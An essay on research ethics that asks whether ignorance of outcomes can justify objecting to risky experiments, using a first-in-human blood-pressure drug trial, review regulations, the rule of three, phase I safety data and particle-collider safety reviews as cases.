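# Whether uncertainty about outcomes can count as an ethical objection to risky experiments

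## The question and the terms it needs

Most experiments on people need a committee's permission before they start. In this process, called ethical review, the committee weighs the harm the experiment might do against what it might teach, then approves the plan, asks for changes or refuses it. Committees have had decades of practice in weighing harms that somebody can describe. Philosophers, scientists and committee members still argue about harms that nobody can describe yet, and about whether a reviewer may object to an experiment because its effects are unknown. The argument has come up over in vitro fertilization, pig-organ transplants, particle colliders, heritable genome editing and plans to infect volunteers with the coronavirus on purpose.

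Suppose a company wants to give a new blood-pressure drug to people for the first time. Forty healthy adults will take it for four weeks, starting at a very low dose. Similar drugs already on sale cause mild dry mouth and drowsiness in about one patient in ten. The company tested the new drug on rats and dogs for six months, so nobody has data on its effects after that. A reviewer might say that drowsy volunteers should not drive, or ask whether the study needs forty people. But suppose she says, "We have no idea what this drug does to a person after a year." It is hard to tell at first whether this is an objection to the trial or just a description of every new drug.

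Her remark is accurate as a description. Kimmelman (2012), in *A theoretical framework for early human studies*, points out that researchers starting human trials often have little basis for anticipating many of a drug's toxic effects, and cannot put reasonable limits on the probability of the ones they do anticipate. They typically start with the lowest dose that might plausibly have some biological effect and raise it until toxic effects appear, so some volunteers receive too much. Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old, died in a first-in-human gene therapy trial in 1999, and his death still shapes how ethicists think about protecting participants, according to *Who should be included in first-in-human trials?*, a review of the ethical literature.

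### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

"We don't know" describes several conditions. The economist Frank Knight is usually credited with distinguishing known chances from unmeasurable ones in a 1921 book, which Rakow (2023) re-examines in *Risk, uncertainty and prophet*. Research ethicists now often use three terms. Solbakk, Bentzen and colleagues (2020) use them in *Back to WHAT?* to argue against coronavirus challenge trials, in which researchers would vaccinate volunteers and then deliberately expose them to the virus.

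A risk is a possible harm whose probability someone can estimate from evidence. A gambler who will lose his money if he draws the ace of spades from an ordinary deck cannot tell whether he will draw it, but he knows the chance is 1 in 52. Studying the deck further would not help him. Schnarr and Mertz (2022), in *States of Uncertainty, Risk–Benefit Assessment and Early Clinical Research*, make the same point about a fair die, where someone who knows every possible outcome and its odds still cannot tell which will occur. Dry mouth in the drug trial comes close to being a risk in this sense, because researchers can estimate its probability from thousands of patients on similar drugs.

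Uncertainty is the condition in which people can name the possible harms but do not know their probabilities, or know them only as a wide range. The card deck example comes from *Why continuing uncertainties are no reason to postpone challenge trials* (Steel, Buchak and Eyal, 2020), which contrasts it with the chance that COVID-19 kills an infected person in their twenties. Early in the pandemic the best guess was 0.03%, but the paper allows that the evidence might have fitted anything from 0.003% to 0.3%. Everyone knew that the possible harm was death, but nobody had an estimate of its probability that deserved the confidence one has in 1 in 52. In the drug trial, liver damage might be an uncertain harm in this sense if a few of the rats showed odd liver readings and no one could say how often the same would happen in people.

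Ignorance means that nobody has thought of some of the possible outcomes. It is hard to illustrate, because once someone writes down a harm as an example, that harm counts as uncertainty instead. Clear cases can be identified only afterwards. Kimmelman mentions early trials in which researchers discovered an unexpected toxic effect on the heart and learned that they had to monitor it. Before that, they had no reason to think a safeguard was missing. Faulkner, Feduzi and Runde (2016) list other fields' names for the same condition, including "unforeseen contingencies" and "unawareness" from economics and "state space uncertainty" from philosophy, the state space being the list of ways things might turn out. Ignorance is seldom total. Schnarr and Mertz observe that it can concern a single detail that nobody knows affects the result.

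Authors use these terms differently. Kimmelman's "ignorance" includes unknown probabilities as well as unknown outcomes, while some decision theorists speak of a "decision under ignorance" when they can list every outcome and lack only the probabilities. The categories also lack sharp boundaries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) explains that strictly known probabilities belong to textbook cases like dice and coins, and that people who treat a real decision as one under risk have chosen to simplify it. Even the one-in-ten figure for dry mouth is borrowed from other drugs. If any doubt about a probability were enough to stop an experiment, the reviewer would have to stop all of them, so an objection from uncertainty has to be an objection to some degree or kind of uncertainty.

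### How strong an objection is, and how long it lasts

Drowsiness caused by a drug trial counts against running it, but a good enough reason for the trial can outweigh the drowsiness. Philosophers call a consideration like this a pro tanto reason. A decisive objection, by contrast, rules an act out whatever the benefits. Solbakk and colleagues quote an example from the commentary on a set of international health research guidelines, according to which deliberately infecting healthy people with anthrax or Ebola would be unacceptable even if it led to an effective vaccine.

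An objection can be decisive now without being permanent. The commentary bases its verdict on Ebola and anthrax on the high death rate without effective treatment, so a good treatment would reopen the question. Much of the opposition to coronavirus challenge trials was also conditional. The bioethicist Christine Grady, whom Steel and colleagues quote, would not take such a trial "off the table" but did not think researchers were ready for it. Kahn, Henry and colleagues (2020) put the time limit in their title, *For now, it's unethical to use human challenge studies*. Solbakk and colleagues hold that the interests of the participant forbid the trials outright, but only "at the present time", while researchers would be using the virus at full strength and had no rescue treatment. The drowsiness caused by the blood-pressure drug, by contrast, is a weak objection that will still apply in twenty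 years.

Anyone who objects to an experiment by saying "not yet" should say what evidence would be enough. If the reviewer asks for a two-year study in dogs, the company can do that before any volunteer takes a tablet, and her objection then either lapses or becomes a specific worry about something the dogs developed. If she instead asks for a ten-year safety record in people, her condition can't be met, because that record could come only from the experiment she opposes until she has it.

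### The two positions

On the bounding view, a committee should weigh only the side-effects for which it has evidence and ask whether anyone can bound the long-term effects. To bound an effect is to give a justified upper limit on how likely, how large or how lasting the harm could be. In the drug trial the known side-effects are mild. If the drug leaves the body within two days, and four weeks of tablets fall well within the six months that the animals tolerated, there is some ground for a limit on lasting harm too. The reviewer cannot weigh what is still unknown, and refusing the trial would not reduce it. Parker (2020) gives part of the reasoning in *The ethical cost of doing nothing*, a defence of gene-editing research on monkeys. He argues that a committee that turns down a study because of a known risk avoids that risk, whereas one that turns it down because of true uncertainty leaves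 everybody as uncertain as before and leaves patients with the disease they already have. Parker draws this contrast too sharply, because refusing the drug trial also spares forty volunteers any harm the drug would have done them, predictable or not. He is still right that refusal does not reduce the uncertainty, but that does not show that refusal achieves nothing.

The opposing, precautionary view is that not knowing what will happen is itself a reason not to proceed. On this view, the possibility of effects nobody can describe makes an experiment worse, even when the effects people can describe look mild, and a reviewer who cannot say what the volunteers face is poorly placed to justify exposing them to it. Solbakk and colleagues argue for what they call an ethics of precaution. They hold that so little was known about the effects of the coronavirus that it would have been very hard to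 justify enrolling even COVID-19 researchers, the best-informed volunteers available, since they too were "deeply ignorant". Supporters of the precautionary view disagree about its strength, and some treat the lack of knowledge as only one pro tanto reason among others. The view does not follow from the precautionary principle, the family of rules that call for protective measures before a harm has been proved. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the treaties that contain the principle apply it where there is a scientifically reasonable suspicion of danger. Odd liver readings in rats could meet that condition, but the mere thought that something might go wrong could not.

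### Four ways in which not knowing might count

When the reviewer says that nobody knows what the drug does after a year, she could be making any of four complaints.

She may want to put extra weight on the harm side by adding an entry, alongside dry mouth and drowsiness, for any harms missing from the list. *Vaccine-enhanced disease*, a paper on vaccines that worsen the disease they target, gives this some support by presenting an ethical case for minimising uncertainty as well as risk. But it is hard to decide how much weight the entry should have. Schnarr and Mertz describe interviews in which researchers and committee members tried out a "risk matrix", a grid for rating the possible harms of gene therapy and genome editing. Some found it helpful but made clear that they could not use it to assess harms for which there was little or no evidence. An objection of this type is pro tanto,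 because enough benefit can outweigh it.

A reviewer may instead object that the file contains too little information to judge whether the trial is acceptable. She can say this without claiming that the trial is more harmful than it looks. Reviewers seem to lack such information rather often. Hill (2014), in *Risk assessment in clinical trials*, cites a 2002 study by H. E. M. van Luijn in which up to two-thirds of respondents found that trial protocols gave too little information on the likelihood of risks and benefits. The missing information need not concern harm. Solbakk and colleagues report that when an ethics committee at the US National Institutes of Health decided against a challenge trial with the Zika virus, it cited uncertainty about the danger to participants and others, about how long protection would have to last, and about the study's value to society. Doubt about a study's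 value does not add to its harms, but a committee needs to know that value to weigh it against the harms. Answering this objection requires better evidence, not a larger promised benefit, and a committee can send the protocol back and ask for that evidence.

The reviewer may instead be thinking about the consent form. Suppose it lists two side-effects, and a year after signing it a volunteer develops a third that nobody had heard of. It is then unclear whether he agreed to that risk. Solbakk and colleagues find it difficult to see how consent to coronavirus infection could be truly informed when so much about the disease was unknown, and they regard valid consent as an absolute requirement. On their view, no benefit to other people can make up for the lack of it. Steel and colleagues reply that researchers need only share their best current understanding, including how incomplete it is. *Uncertainty,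 error and informed consent to challenge trials of COVID-19 vaccines* (2020) objects that Steel and colleagues have misjudged how different forms of ignorance affect a person's ability to consent.

Finally, she may think that exposing people to an unknown hazard wrongs them, whether or not it ever harms them. Someone who throws a brick off a tall building without looking has treated the people below badly even if it lands on empty pavement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that each person has a prima facie right (one that other considerations can override) not to be put at risk by what others do. The right must be overridden often, or nobody could drive through a town. Volunteers who understand the situation can perhaps waive it, but third parties, who may be harmed without taking part in the experiment, have not. The Zika committee had fetuses and sexual partners in mind,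 and the blood-pressure drug might affect a child whom a volunteer conceives during the trial. The right is easiest to defend where someone can name the hazard. If it also covered every hazard nobody has thought of, it would seem to forbid almost anything new, so people who rely on it need to explain which unknown hazards it covers.

A person may accept one of these complaints and reject the others. Steel and colleagues deny that uncertainty undermines the consent of competent adults or gives committees a reason to forbid them from joining a challenge trial. But for trials on children, or on adults who cannot decide for themselves, they think a committee may well be right to treat an uncertain risk as though it were near the top of its range, which is one way of giving more weight to harm. Someone else might think this extra weight counts the same worry twice, and accept that the forty volunteers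 can consent, but still refuse to let the drug trial begin until the company has shown that the drug does not damage sperm.

All four complaints are about what an experiment will do. Uncertainty about moral status is a separate problem. It concerns whether an embryo or a monkey has interests that count morally, and how much they count, and it would remain even if researchers knew every outcome in advance.

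## What the rules of ethical review say about unforeseeable risk

The reviewer who worries about the blood-pressure drug can appeal to her committee's written rules instead of arguing from first principles. The rules address missing knowledge in several ways, and their wording supports her in some places and the company in others.

### Nuremberg, Belmont and Helsinki

The oldest of these texts, *The Nuremberg Code*, was issued in 1947 at the trial of doctors who had experimented on concentration camp prisoners. Its fifth principle bars experiments if there is "an a priori reason to believe" they will kill or disable someone, meaning a reason available before the experiment starts. Under this wording, an objector needs grounds for expecting death or injury, and not knowing what will happen is not enough. The principle does not specify how likely the death or injury has to be.

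Other principles in the Code narrow the gap. Researchers must build on animal experiments and existing knowledge of the disease. They must prepare for "even remote possibilities" of injury, disability or death, and be ready to stop if continuing is likely to cause them. They cannot prepare specifically for a harm that nobody has thought of, but a resuscitation team nearby can help in many emergencies that no one predicted. The fifth principle has a hesitant exception ("except, perhaps") for experiments in which the doctors are also subjects. The exception may be a test of the doctors' good faith, since their taking part does not make the experiment any safer for the other subjects.

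*The Belmont Report* (1979), written by a US national commission, is more methodical. It asks committees for a "systematic, nonarbitrary analysis" of risks and benefits, in which they separate the nature of a possible harm from its probability and magnitude and check the researchers' estimates against known facts and other studies. In the drug trial, they can do this for dry mouth, only in part for liver damage, and not at all for a harm nobody has imagined. The commissioners admitted that numbers would seldom be available. They also saw that avoiding harm requires learning what is harmful, and that people may be exposed to risk in the process. They concluded that somebody has to decide when the search for that knowledge is justified. This is milder than the circularity charge, that an objection from ignorance defeats itself.

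Both sides can quote the World Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki* (adopted in 1964, last revised in 2024). Researchers must compare "predictable risks and burdens" with "foreseeable benefits", which sounds like the bounding view and leaves out unforeseen benefits as well as unforeseen harms. But they may not begin unless they are confident that the risks "have been adequately assessed and can be satisfactorily managed". A researcher on the blood-pressure trial could be confident that she had assessed everything six months of animal data can show, but not confident about what happens after a year. The Declaration does not define "adequately", so it does not settle whether she may start.

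### The US Common Rule

The Common Rule governs human research conducted or funded by US federal agencies. It allows an institutional review board (the American name for an ethics committee) to approve a study only if the risks to participants are reasonable in relation to the expected benefits and the importance of the knowledge the study may produce. The board should not count "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as effects on public policy, among those risks (Department of Health and Human Services, *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text*, 2018).

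This instruction covers only the long-term effects of applying the knowledge gained from research. An instruction to ignore long-term effects in general would go further than the bounding view does. If a volunteer's kidneys fail five years after the trial because of the tablets, that is a harm of the research, and a board that can foresee it has to weigh it. If the drug succeeds and insurers then press it on patients who would do better with exercise, that is an effect of applying the knowledge, and the board should leave it out. The instruction applies however certain the effects are, so a board whose members felt sure that people would misuse the results would still have to set the misuse aside. The best explanation is probably a division of labour, in which legislators and regulators deal with what society does with a discovery.

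The US rules on consent deal with ignorance more directly. Researchers must describe any "reasonably foreseeable" risks to each participant. When appropriate, they must add that the treatment may involve risks to the participant, or to an embryo or fetus, that are "currently unforeseeable". The drafters must have expected some studies with unforeseeable risks to go ahead, because this statement is written for people who are being asked to join one. That is strong evidence that the rules do not treat ignorance as a decisive objection by itself. Whether signing such a statement is valid consent to whatever happens is a separate dispute.

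Other provisions deal with surprises after a study has begun. Researchers must tell participants about significant new findings that might change their minds about staying, and boards normally review the riskier studies at least once a year. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2020), a board may also suspend a study associated with "unexpected serious harm". These rules work well for harms that appear early and go away once the volunteer stops taking the drug, but they do little for a volunteer whose harm appears ten years later, or for the first person to suffer an irreversible harm.

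### Clinical holds

In the United States, a company must also apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before giving an experimental drug to people. It may start the trial 30 days after the agency receives the application unless the agency imposes a clinical hold, an order that delays or suspends the trial. The eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, lists the grounds for a hold. In Phase 1, the earliest stage of human testing, one ground is that participants would face "an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury". A separate ground is that the application lacks the information required to assess the risks.

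Because insufficient information is a separate ground for a hold, the FDA can stop a trial without finding that it is dangerous. A reviewer's objection that there is too little information to judge the risk therefore has legal force, at least at the FDA. The objection delays the trial until the company corrects the deficiency or otherwise satisfies the agency, which must reply within 30 days to a complete response. If every trial of the drug stays on hold for a year, the agency may declare the application inactive, and it may terminate an application that has been inactive for five years.

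The ground refers only to information that the regulations require in an application, such as the results of animal and laboratory work. It does not extend to a ten-year safety record in people, which no first application could contain. The rule therefore keeps first trials possible, but it also lets trials begin with a good deal still unknown.

Some commenters on the draft rule thought even this kind of power went too far. According to the FDA's *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations*, one argued in the 1980s that nobody should interrupt a planned trial without a well-founded concern for participants' safety. The agency defended its power to stop badly designed trials after Phase 1, replying that a hold spares people the risks of a study with no scientific value. It had deliberately limited its Phase 1 holds to protecting participants' safety, to avoid impeding innovation.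 But the grounds for a Phase 1 hold include insufficient information to assess the risks, so the agency evidently thinks that protecting people from a risk includes being able to assess it.

The FDA can also put a trial on hold because its planners were too cautious. If a drug is for a life-threatening disease that affects both sexes, the company generally may not exclude men or women who could have children just because of a "potential risk" that the drug will damage their fertility or their offspring. The rule's drafters evidently thought that excluding patients who are likely to die without treatment was worse than exposing them to an uncertain hazard. Healthy adults have no illness that would justify the risk, so a company testing a drug in them has much better grounds for waiting until it has tested the drug's effect on sperm.

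### Caps on risk

None of these texts sets a numerical limit on the risk to consenting adults. When research offers no benefit to participants who cannot consent, guidelines in many countries allow only minimal risk or slightly more. Some ethicists want a limit for everybody. One proposal is that no healthy volunteer should face more than a 1% chance of serious harm, which includes death, permanent disability and severe illness. Others would base the limit on the risk of living kidney donation, because most people already accept that an adult may take that risk for someone else's benefit. Well under one donor in a thousand dies from donating a kidney, so this standard allows a lower risk of death than the 1% limit, under which the whole 1% could be a risk of death.

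The case for a cap on risk is clearest in extreme cases. Suppose ten volunteers each face a 50% chance of death in a study with a 1-in-10,000 chance of finding a treatment that would save 100,000 lives. On average, five volunteers would die and ten patients would be saved. Hardly any committee would approve this study, although a committee that only weighed expected harms against expected benefits would have to approve it.

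It is hard to explain why the risks of research should be capped even when participants consent. One answer is that very risky studies would destroy public trust in research, but this seems to permit the same studies if nobody finds out about them. A better answer is that people make mistakes about their own interests. They would almost never gain from being able to authorise somebody to play Russian roulette with them, so they are better off if such permission doesn't count. Some opponents of caps reply that competent adults may decide what happens to their own bodies. Utilitarian opponents reply that a large enough benefit to others can justify any risk.

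Opponents also question the basis for the number, since no moral theory favours a limit of 1 in 8,000 over 1 in 10,000. The comparison with kidney donors shows that volunteers are treated no worse than donors, but not that the donors' risk is acceptable. The benefit is also less direct in research. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Clinical Research* observes that almost nobody objects when a healthy adult gives a kidney to a sick sibling, and that people grow more uneasy as the path from risk to benefit gets longer. A volunteer may help some future stranger, if later studies succeed and a company makes the drug at a price patients can pay.

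The main problem with a cap on risk is that the reviewer needs a probability to compare with it. When estimates for a known harm range from below the cap to above it, as with coronavirus challenge trials, she has to decide which to use. For harms nobody has thought of, she has no estimate at all. She could apply the cap only to the listed harms, but that would not address her worry about unforeseen ones.

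Alternatively, she could demand evidence that the total risk of serious harm is below 1%. If a drug seriously harmed 1 person in 100, a group of 300 people would all escape serious harm only about one time in twenty. So 300 unharmed people would be fairly good evidence that the risk is below 1% for the period in which they were observed. For the first volunteer, the evidence has to come from animals and similar drugs, and a 1% limit won't reassure people who distrust that evidence.

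### When not knowing permits a trial

In trials that compare treatments, uncertainty about which one is better makes the experiment permissible. Suppose doctors randomise patients between two treatments, letting chance decide who gets which. If they already know that one treatment is better, they are deliberately giving some patients worse care. They avoid this when there is clinical equipoise, which *The risk-benefit task of research ethics committees* (Bernabe, van Thiel and colleagues, 2012) defines with a quotation as "honest professional disagreement in the community of expert practitioners" about the preferred treatment.

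Equipoise requires disagreement within the profession, but an individual doctor may be quite sure of the answer. In 1747 the ship's surgeon James Lind divided twelve sailors with scurvy into six pairs and gave each pair a different remedy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's article, he felt strongly that sea water was a bad idea, but he gave it to two of the men to find out whether he or its supporters were right. The pair who ate oranges and lemons were back at work within a week. Because other people were using sea water, a modern committee might find equipoise despite Lind's strong opinion, though it would also ask whether the sailors had agreed to take part.

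Equipoise permits research because the patient's prospects are no worse in the trial than outside it. If the evidence gives a patient a 70% chance of recovery on either of two drugs, choosing between them by coin toss also gives him a 70% chance. One drug will probably turn out to have been better for him, but nobody could have told him in advance which one, and he would have received one of them anyway outside the trial.

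The forty healthy adults in the blood-pressure trial are in a different position. They would otherwise go home in good health, and the drug can do almost nothing for them except harm, so nearly any surprise would be a bad one. Uncertainty makes the results of both trials worth having. In the comparison of two treatments, it also means that participants give up nothing they could have identified beforehand, which is not true of the healthy adults. Uncertainty can therefore support one trial and count against another, and patients with a fatal disease and no good treatment fall somewhere in between for the same reason.

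Ignorance differs from equipoise, which is honest disagreement among experts about which treatment is better. Experts who disagree about two drugs usually have evidence about both, but if nobody has studied a substance, experts have not formed opinions about it. Ignorance and equipoise can also occur together. A new drug may look as good as an old one over six months but lack the old one's thirty-year record. Experts who give weight to that gap may prefer the old drug, in which case they have already counted the new drug's unknown long-term effects against it.

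Not everyone treats equipoise as necessary. Bernabe and colleagues describe two rival procedures for committees. Component analysis, which Charles Weijer and Paul Miller developed, requires equipoise for the parts of a study meant to treat participants. For the other parts, such as extra blood samples, risks must be minimised and reasonable in relation to the knowledge gained. The net risk test, from David Wendler and Franklin Miller, does not require equipoise. A committee subtracts the potential clinical benefit to the participant from the risk, then asks whether the remaining risk is low enough and justified by the value to society. The Stanford Encyclopedia's article gives a case where the difference matters. Researchers might compare a cheap drug with a more expensive one that is known to work somewhat better, to learn whether the extra effect is worth the price. Patients on the cheap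 drug do slightly worse than they could have, but some would still call the trial justified.

### What the rules settle and what they leave to judgement

The rules cover some versions of the reviewer's objection. If she objects that the application lacks required animal results, an American regulator can stop the trial for that reason alone. If she fears that politicians will misuse the findings, she should not consider that under the Common Rule. If she objects only that some effects must be unforeseeable, the usual response is to add a sentence to the consent form and monitor the trial more closely.

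The rules do not specify how much information is enough. Bernabe and colleagues cite a 2001 finding by a US national advisory commission that review boards had "no clear criteria" for judging whether risks are reasonable. They propose that committee members score and weight each possible effect, so that disagreements become visible. Their example compares two psychiatric drugs on matters such as grave side-effects and suicidal thoughts, in a table where every column needs a heading. A member who worries about something unnamed could add a column called "other", but the method gives no guidance on what to put in it.

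Whether a risk is "reasonably foreseeable" is also a matter of judgement, because what people foresee depends on how hard they have looked. A company that ran only short animal studies would have fewer risks to disclose than a company that ran long ones. Requirements for prior laboratory and animal work guard against this, but somebody still has to decide how much of that work is enough.

The rules also give less protection to people outside the study. The Common Rule's test for approval concerns "risks to subjects", although the committee that considered the Zika trial also worried about fetuses and sexual partners. A particle collider has no research subjects, so a physicist doesn't need such a committee's permission to build one, whatever risks it might pose to other people.

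## Weighing known side-effects and bounding long-term effects

Because the rules leave so much to judgement, a committee needs some view about how to treat unknown effects. Defenders of the bounding view could argue as follows. A committee choosing whether to approve an experiment, refuse it or ask for changes should compare the likely results of each choice. It can compare harms only if it has evidence about them, and without evidence it has no size or probability to weigh. Refusing the experiment would not supply that evidence either. The committee should therefore weigh the side-effects it knows about, ask whether anyone can bound the rest, and do no more.

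### Is the argument any good?

Refusing an experiment has consequences too. Parker points out that people with the psychiatric disorders that researchers hope to study in gene-edited monkeys, and the families who look after them, continue to face "a constant stream of harm" while the committee deliberates. The textbook Bit by Bit also warns against looking only at the risks of acting, and adds that researchers can usually change a design before anyone has to approve or reject it. The harm from refusing varies a great deal. It is serious if patients are dying of a disease that the study might help to treat. If the new blood-pressure drug would join a dozen that already work, a year's delay would do future patients very little harm.

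The claim that nobody can compare a harm without evidence is false if only statistics count as evidence. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), in a discussion of warnings about AI, observes that the engineers who warned NASA against launching the space shuttle Challenger had no large statistical trials to draw on. People who manage risks often have to work with imprecise, contested probabilities based on experts' qualitative judgements, and they can't avoid this when doing nothing is just one of the options. Parker himself uses indirect evidence when he answers the complaint that nobody knows what a new genetic change will do to a monkey. He replies that people have long experience of breeding animals for particular traits, such as aggression in fighting dogs.

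So the claim is plausible only for harms that nobody can describe. Even then, the committee shouldn't ignore a harm just because it can't weigh it. A surveyor who couldn't get into the attic doesn't know what repairs the roof beams need, but he shouldn't value the house as if he had found them sound.

Parker argues that refusing an experiment avoids risk but leaves true uncertainty untouched, and he wants reviewers to treat the two differently. He suspects that committees fail to do so because people reason badly when they don't know the odds. He illustrates this with a puzzle by Daniel Ellsberg. One box holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. Most people choose to draw from the first box when a red ball wins $100, and most of them choose it again when a black ball wins. Parker finds this irrational because people who avoided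 the second box thinking it had too few red balls must think it has plenty of black ones, so they should switch.

The puzzle doesn't support his argument as much as he needs. People may avoid the second box because they dislike not knowing the odds, whatever they believe about the balls. If so, they have no reason to switch. Decision theorists disagree about whether this dislike is reasonable. Someone without it would be indifferent between the boxes, but that is no reason to prefer the experiment. The game also differs from drug trials because an unknown ball is as likely to win as to lose, whereas an unknown effect on a healthy volunteer is much more likely to be harmful than helpful.

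The remaining argument is that refusing a study leaves everybody ignorant. This argument is strong when the study would resolve the uncertainty behind the objection. But the reviewer in the blood-pressure case was worried about what happens after a year, and she won't learn that from a four-week trial.

### Counting people who came to no harm

The simplest way to bound a risk is to count unharmed people, as with the 300 who gave fairly good evidence of a risk below 1%. The same reasoning works for a group of any size. If a drug causes strokes in a fraction p of the people who take it, the probability that nobody in a group of n has a stroke is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual convention is to rule out any p that makes this probability less than 0.05. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives an upper bound on p of about 3/n.

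Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons for groups of more than 30 patients. For 300 people the limit is 1%, as before, and for 10,000 people it is 0.03%. For the forty volunteers in the blood-pressure trial it is about 7%, so even if none of them had a stroke, the drug could still cause strokes in one person in fourteen.

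These figures are ceilings, and the true rate may be zero. Regulatory guidance tells companies to use the rule when they assign a frequency to a side-effect that appeared only after a drug went on sale, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that this can make a side-effect look more common than it is. It is also a mistake to take "no serious adverse events" as proof of safety. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. If nobody tested the volunteers' livers, a report of no serious adverse events is weak evidence that their livers were unharmed.

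One big advantage of counting, for a reviewer who worries about ignorance, is that nobody needs to have thought of the harm in advance. If 300 people took a drug and none became seriously ill, the 1% limit covers strokes, liver failure and any illness that no textbook describes, provided that the researchers would have noticed it.

The limit applies only to the period of observation. Researchers who followed new smokers for a year would find many coughs but no lung cancer, and following a million of them for a year wouldn't help much. Following a thousand people for one year and following a hundred for ten both give a thousand person-years, but the two studies are equivalent only if a harm is as likely to appear in the first year as in the tenth.

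A year of follow-up is evidence about that year only, unless researchers have some account of how the drug works that connects what they have seen with what would happen in year ten. If the body clears the drug within two days, and the drug acts on a receptor that older drugs have acted on for decades, there is some reason to expect no new effects long after the last tablet. If the drug damages DNA or builds up in fat, there is reason to expect new effects even then.

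*Population Exposure* (1995), a European Medicines Agency guideline on drugs for the long-term treatment of conditions that are not life-threatening, recommends that a company usually give the drug to about 1,500 people in all, including 300 to 600 for six months and at least 100 for a year. If none of the 100 has a serious reaction, the company can be reasonably confident that no more than 3% of patients would have one within a year. The company needs more people or a longer study if there is a specific reason to fear late effects, such as evidence from animal studies, from chemically related drugs, or from the way the drug behaves in the body.

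This is close to the bounding view, but it has a weakness. The default rests on the observation that most side-effects first appear within a few months, and the guideline acknowledges that information on timing is incomplete. That information seldom includes harms that take eight years to emerge, because few studies last that long and a doctor may not connect the illness with a drug the patient started years before. Someone with high blood pressure may take tablets for thirty years based on evidence from a hundred people who took them for one year.

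### Serious harm in phase I trials

The first volunteers to take a new drug have no earlier volunteers' results to go on, but the record of other first trials gives some idea of the risks they face. A large study of non-cancer phase I trials, led by the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, found about three serious adverse events per 1,000 participants, according to Penn Today, his university's news service. Half of these events, such as a case of dengue fever, had no link to the drugs or the study procedures.

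*A Meta-Analysis of Adverse Events in the Phase I Clinical Trials* pools 65 trials that one British research unit ran between 2016 and 2021. They enrolled 3,194 people, nearly all healthy. More than half reported an adverse event, but 90% of the events were mild, and the proportions of mild, moderate and severe events were similar among people on a placebo. Fifteen events were serious, or about five per 1,000 participants, which is below the 1% cap that some ethicists propose. First-in-human trials had a lower rate of adverse events, perhaps because they begin with very small doses.

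The risks and benefits are very different for sick people on toxic drugs. *Risk and surrogate benefit for pediatric Phase I trials in oncology* covers 170 cancer trials with 4,604 children, about 2% of whom died of drug-related effects. Roughly 10% responded to treatment, so these children had a chance of benefit that healthy volunteers do not have. A committee that relies on pooled data has to decide which group of past trials a new trial belongs with.

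A committee might use these figures to bound the unknown harms of the blood-pressure drug. The companies behind many of the earlier drugs had not thought of everything either, yet few volunteers came to serious harm. I think this is the best available reply to the reviewer about the four weeks of the trial. But people in the same trial share a drug, so if it is dangerous it may injure several of them. A volunteer about to take a new drug needs to know how often new drugs turn out to be dangerous, and the British data contain at most 65 cases of that kind, not 3,194. Even if none of those drugs had been dangerous, the rule of three would allow that nearly 5% of new drugs are.

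The pooled data also exclude anything that happens after follow-up ends. Some healthy volunteers join one trial after another, and *Advancing Ethics and Policy for Healthy‐Volunteer Research through a Model‐Organism Framework* notes that little is known about the risk they accumulate. A committee that reviews one study at a time cannot take that risk into account.

### Colliders and cosmic rays

Particle physicists have a source of evidence that drug companies lack, because events very like their experiments have been happening in space for billions of years. They needed this evidence in 1999, when the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was about to start colliding gold nuclei. Some people feared that the collisions could destroy the Earth. A collision might create a small black hole that swallowed the planet, shift empty space into a lower-energy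 state that would spread outwards at the speed of light, or make a "strangelet", a hypothetical lump of matter that could convert ordinary nuclei into more of itself.

Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, used both theory and a count of natural collisions to assess the risk that RHIC would destroy space. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, include heavy nuclei that collide with other nuclei. About 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions have taken place in the part of the universe whose effects would have reached us by now, and none of them destroyed space. RHIC would produce about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions. Dividing RHIC's total by the natural total puts the chance that RHIC would destroy space at no more than 2 × 10⁻³⁶.

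Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, made a similar calculation for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a more powerful machine at the CERN laboratory near Geneva. Since the Earth formed, cosmic rays with at least the energy of LHC collisions have struck it more than 3 × 10²² times. That equals running the LHC's whole programme about 100,000 times. The Sun, with its much larger surface, has undergone the equivalent of about a billion such programmes, and all the stars in the visible universe together have undergone the equivalent of about 10³¹.

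The cosmic-ray argument resembles the rule of three, and like the drug version it covers dangers that nobody has thought of. But the Earth's own record gives only a weak bound, because a hundred thousand safe programmes are consistent with a risk of about 3 in 100,000 that the next one is fatal. Few people would accept that risk for the whole planet. The stronger bounds depend on the survival of the Sun and other stars, and on the assumption that cosmic-ray collisions are similar enough to those in the machine.

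When a cosmic ray hits a stationary nucleus, the products fly off at high speed and might pass straight through the Earth. In a collider, the two beams meet head-on, so the products could be slow enough to stay. Ellis and colleagues reply that electrically charged black holes from cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth or the Sun anyway. Neutral ones would have stopped inside white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are far denser, and the dangerous kinds would have destroyed those stars long before they reached the ages astronomers observe.

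The strangelet argument is harder to complete. Iron nuclei have hit iron on the Moon's surface about 10²⁸ times without destroying the Moon. But if strangelets come only from collisions of gold with gold, and come out at rest, the Moon's survival is not evidence of safety. The physicists Dar, De Rujula and Heinz made those pessimistic assumptions and considered collisions in open space, where a strangelet would eventually drift into a star and blow it up. The observed rate of exploding stars then limits how often strangelets could be produced. Others pointed out that this limit also fails if strangelets decay before they reach a star. Jaffe and colleagues concede that no bound holds under "arbitrarily poor physics assumptions". They say their main reason for confidence is theoretical, since a disaster would require four things that physicists consider unlikely.

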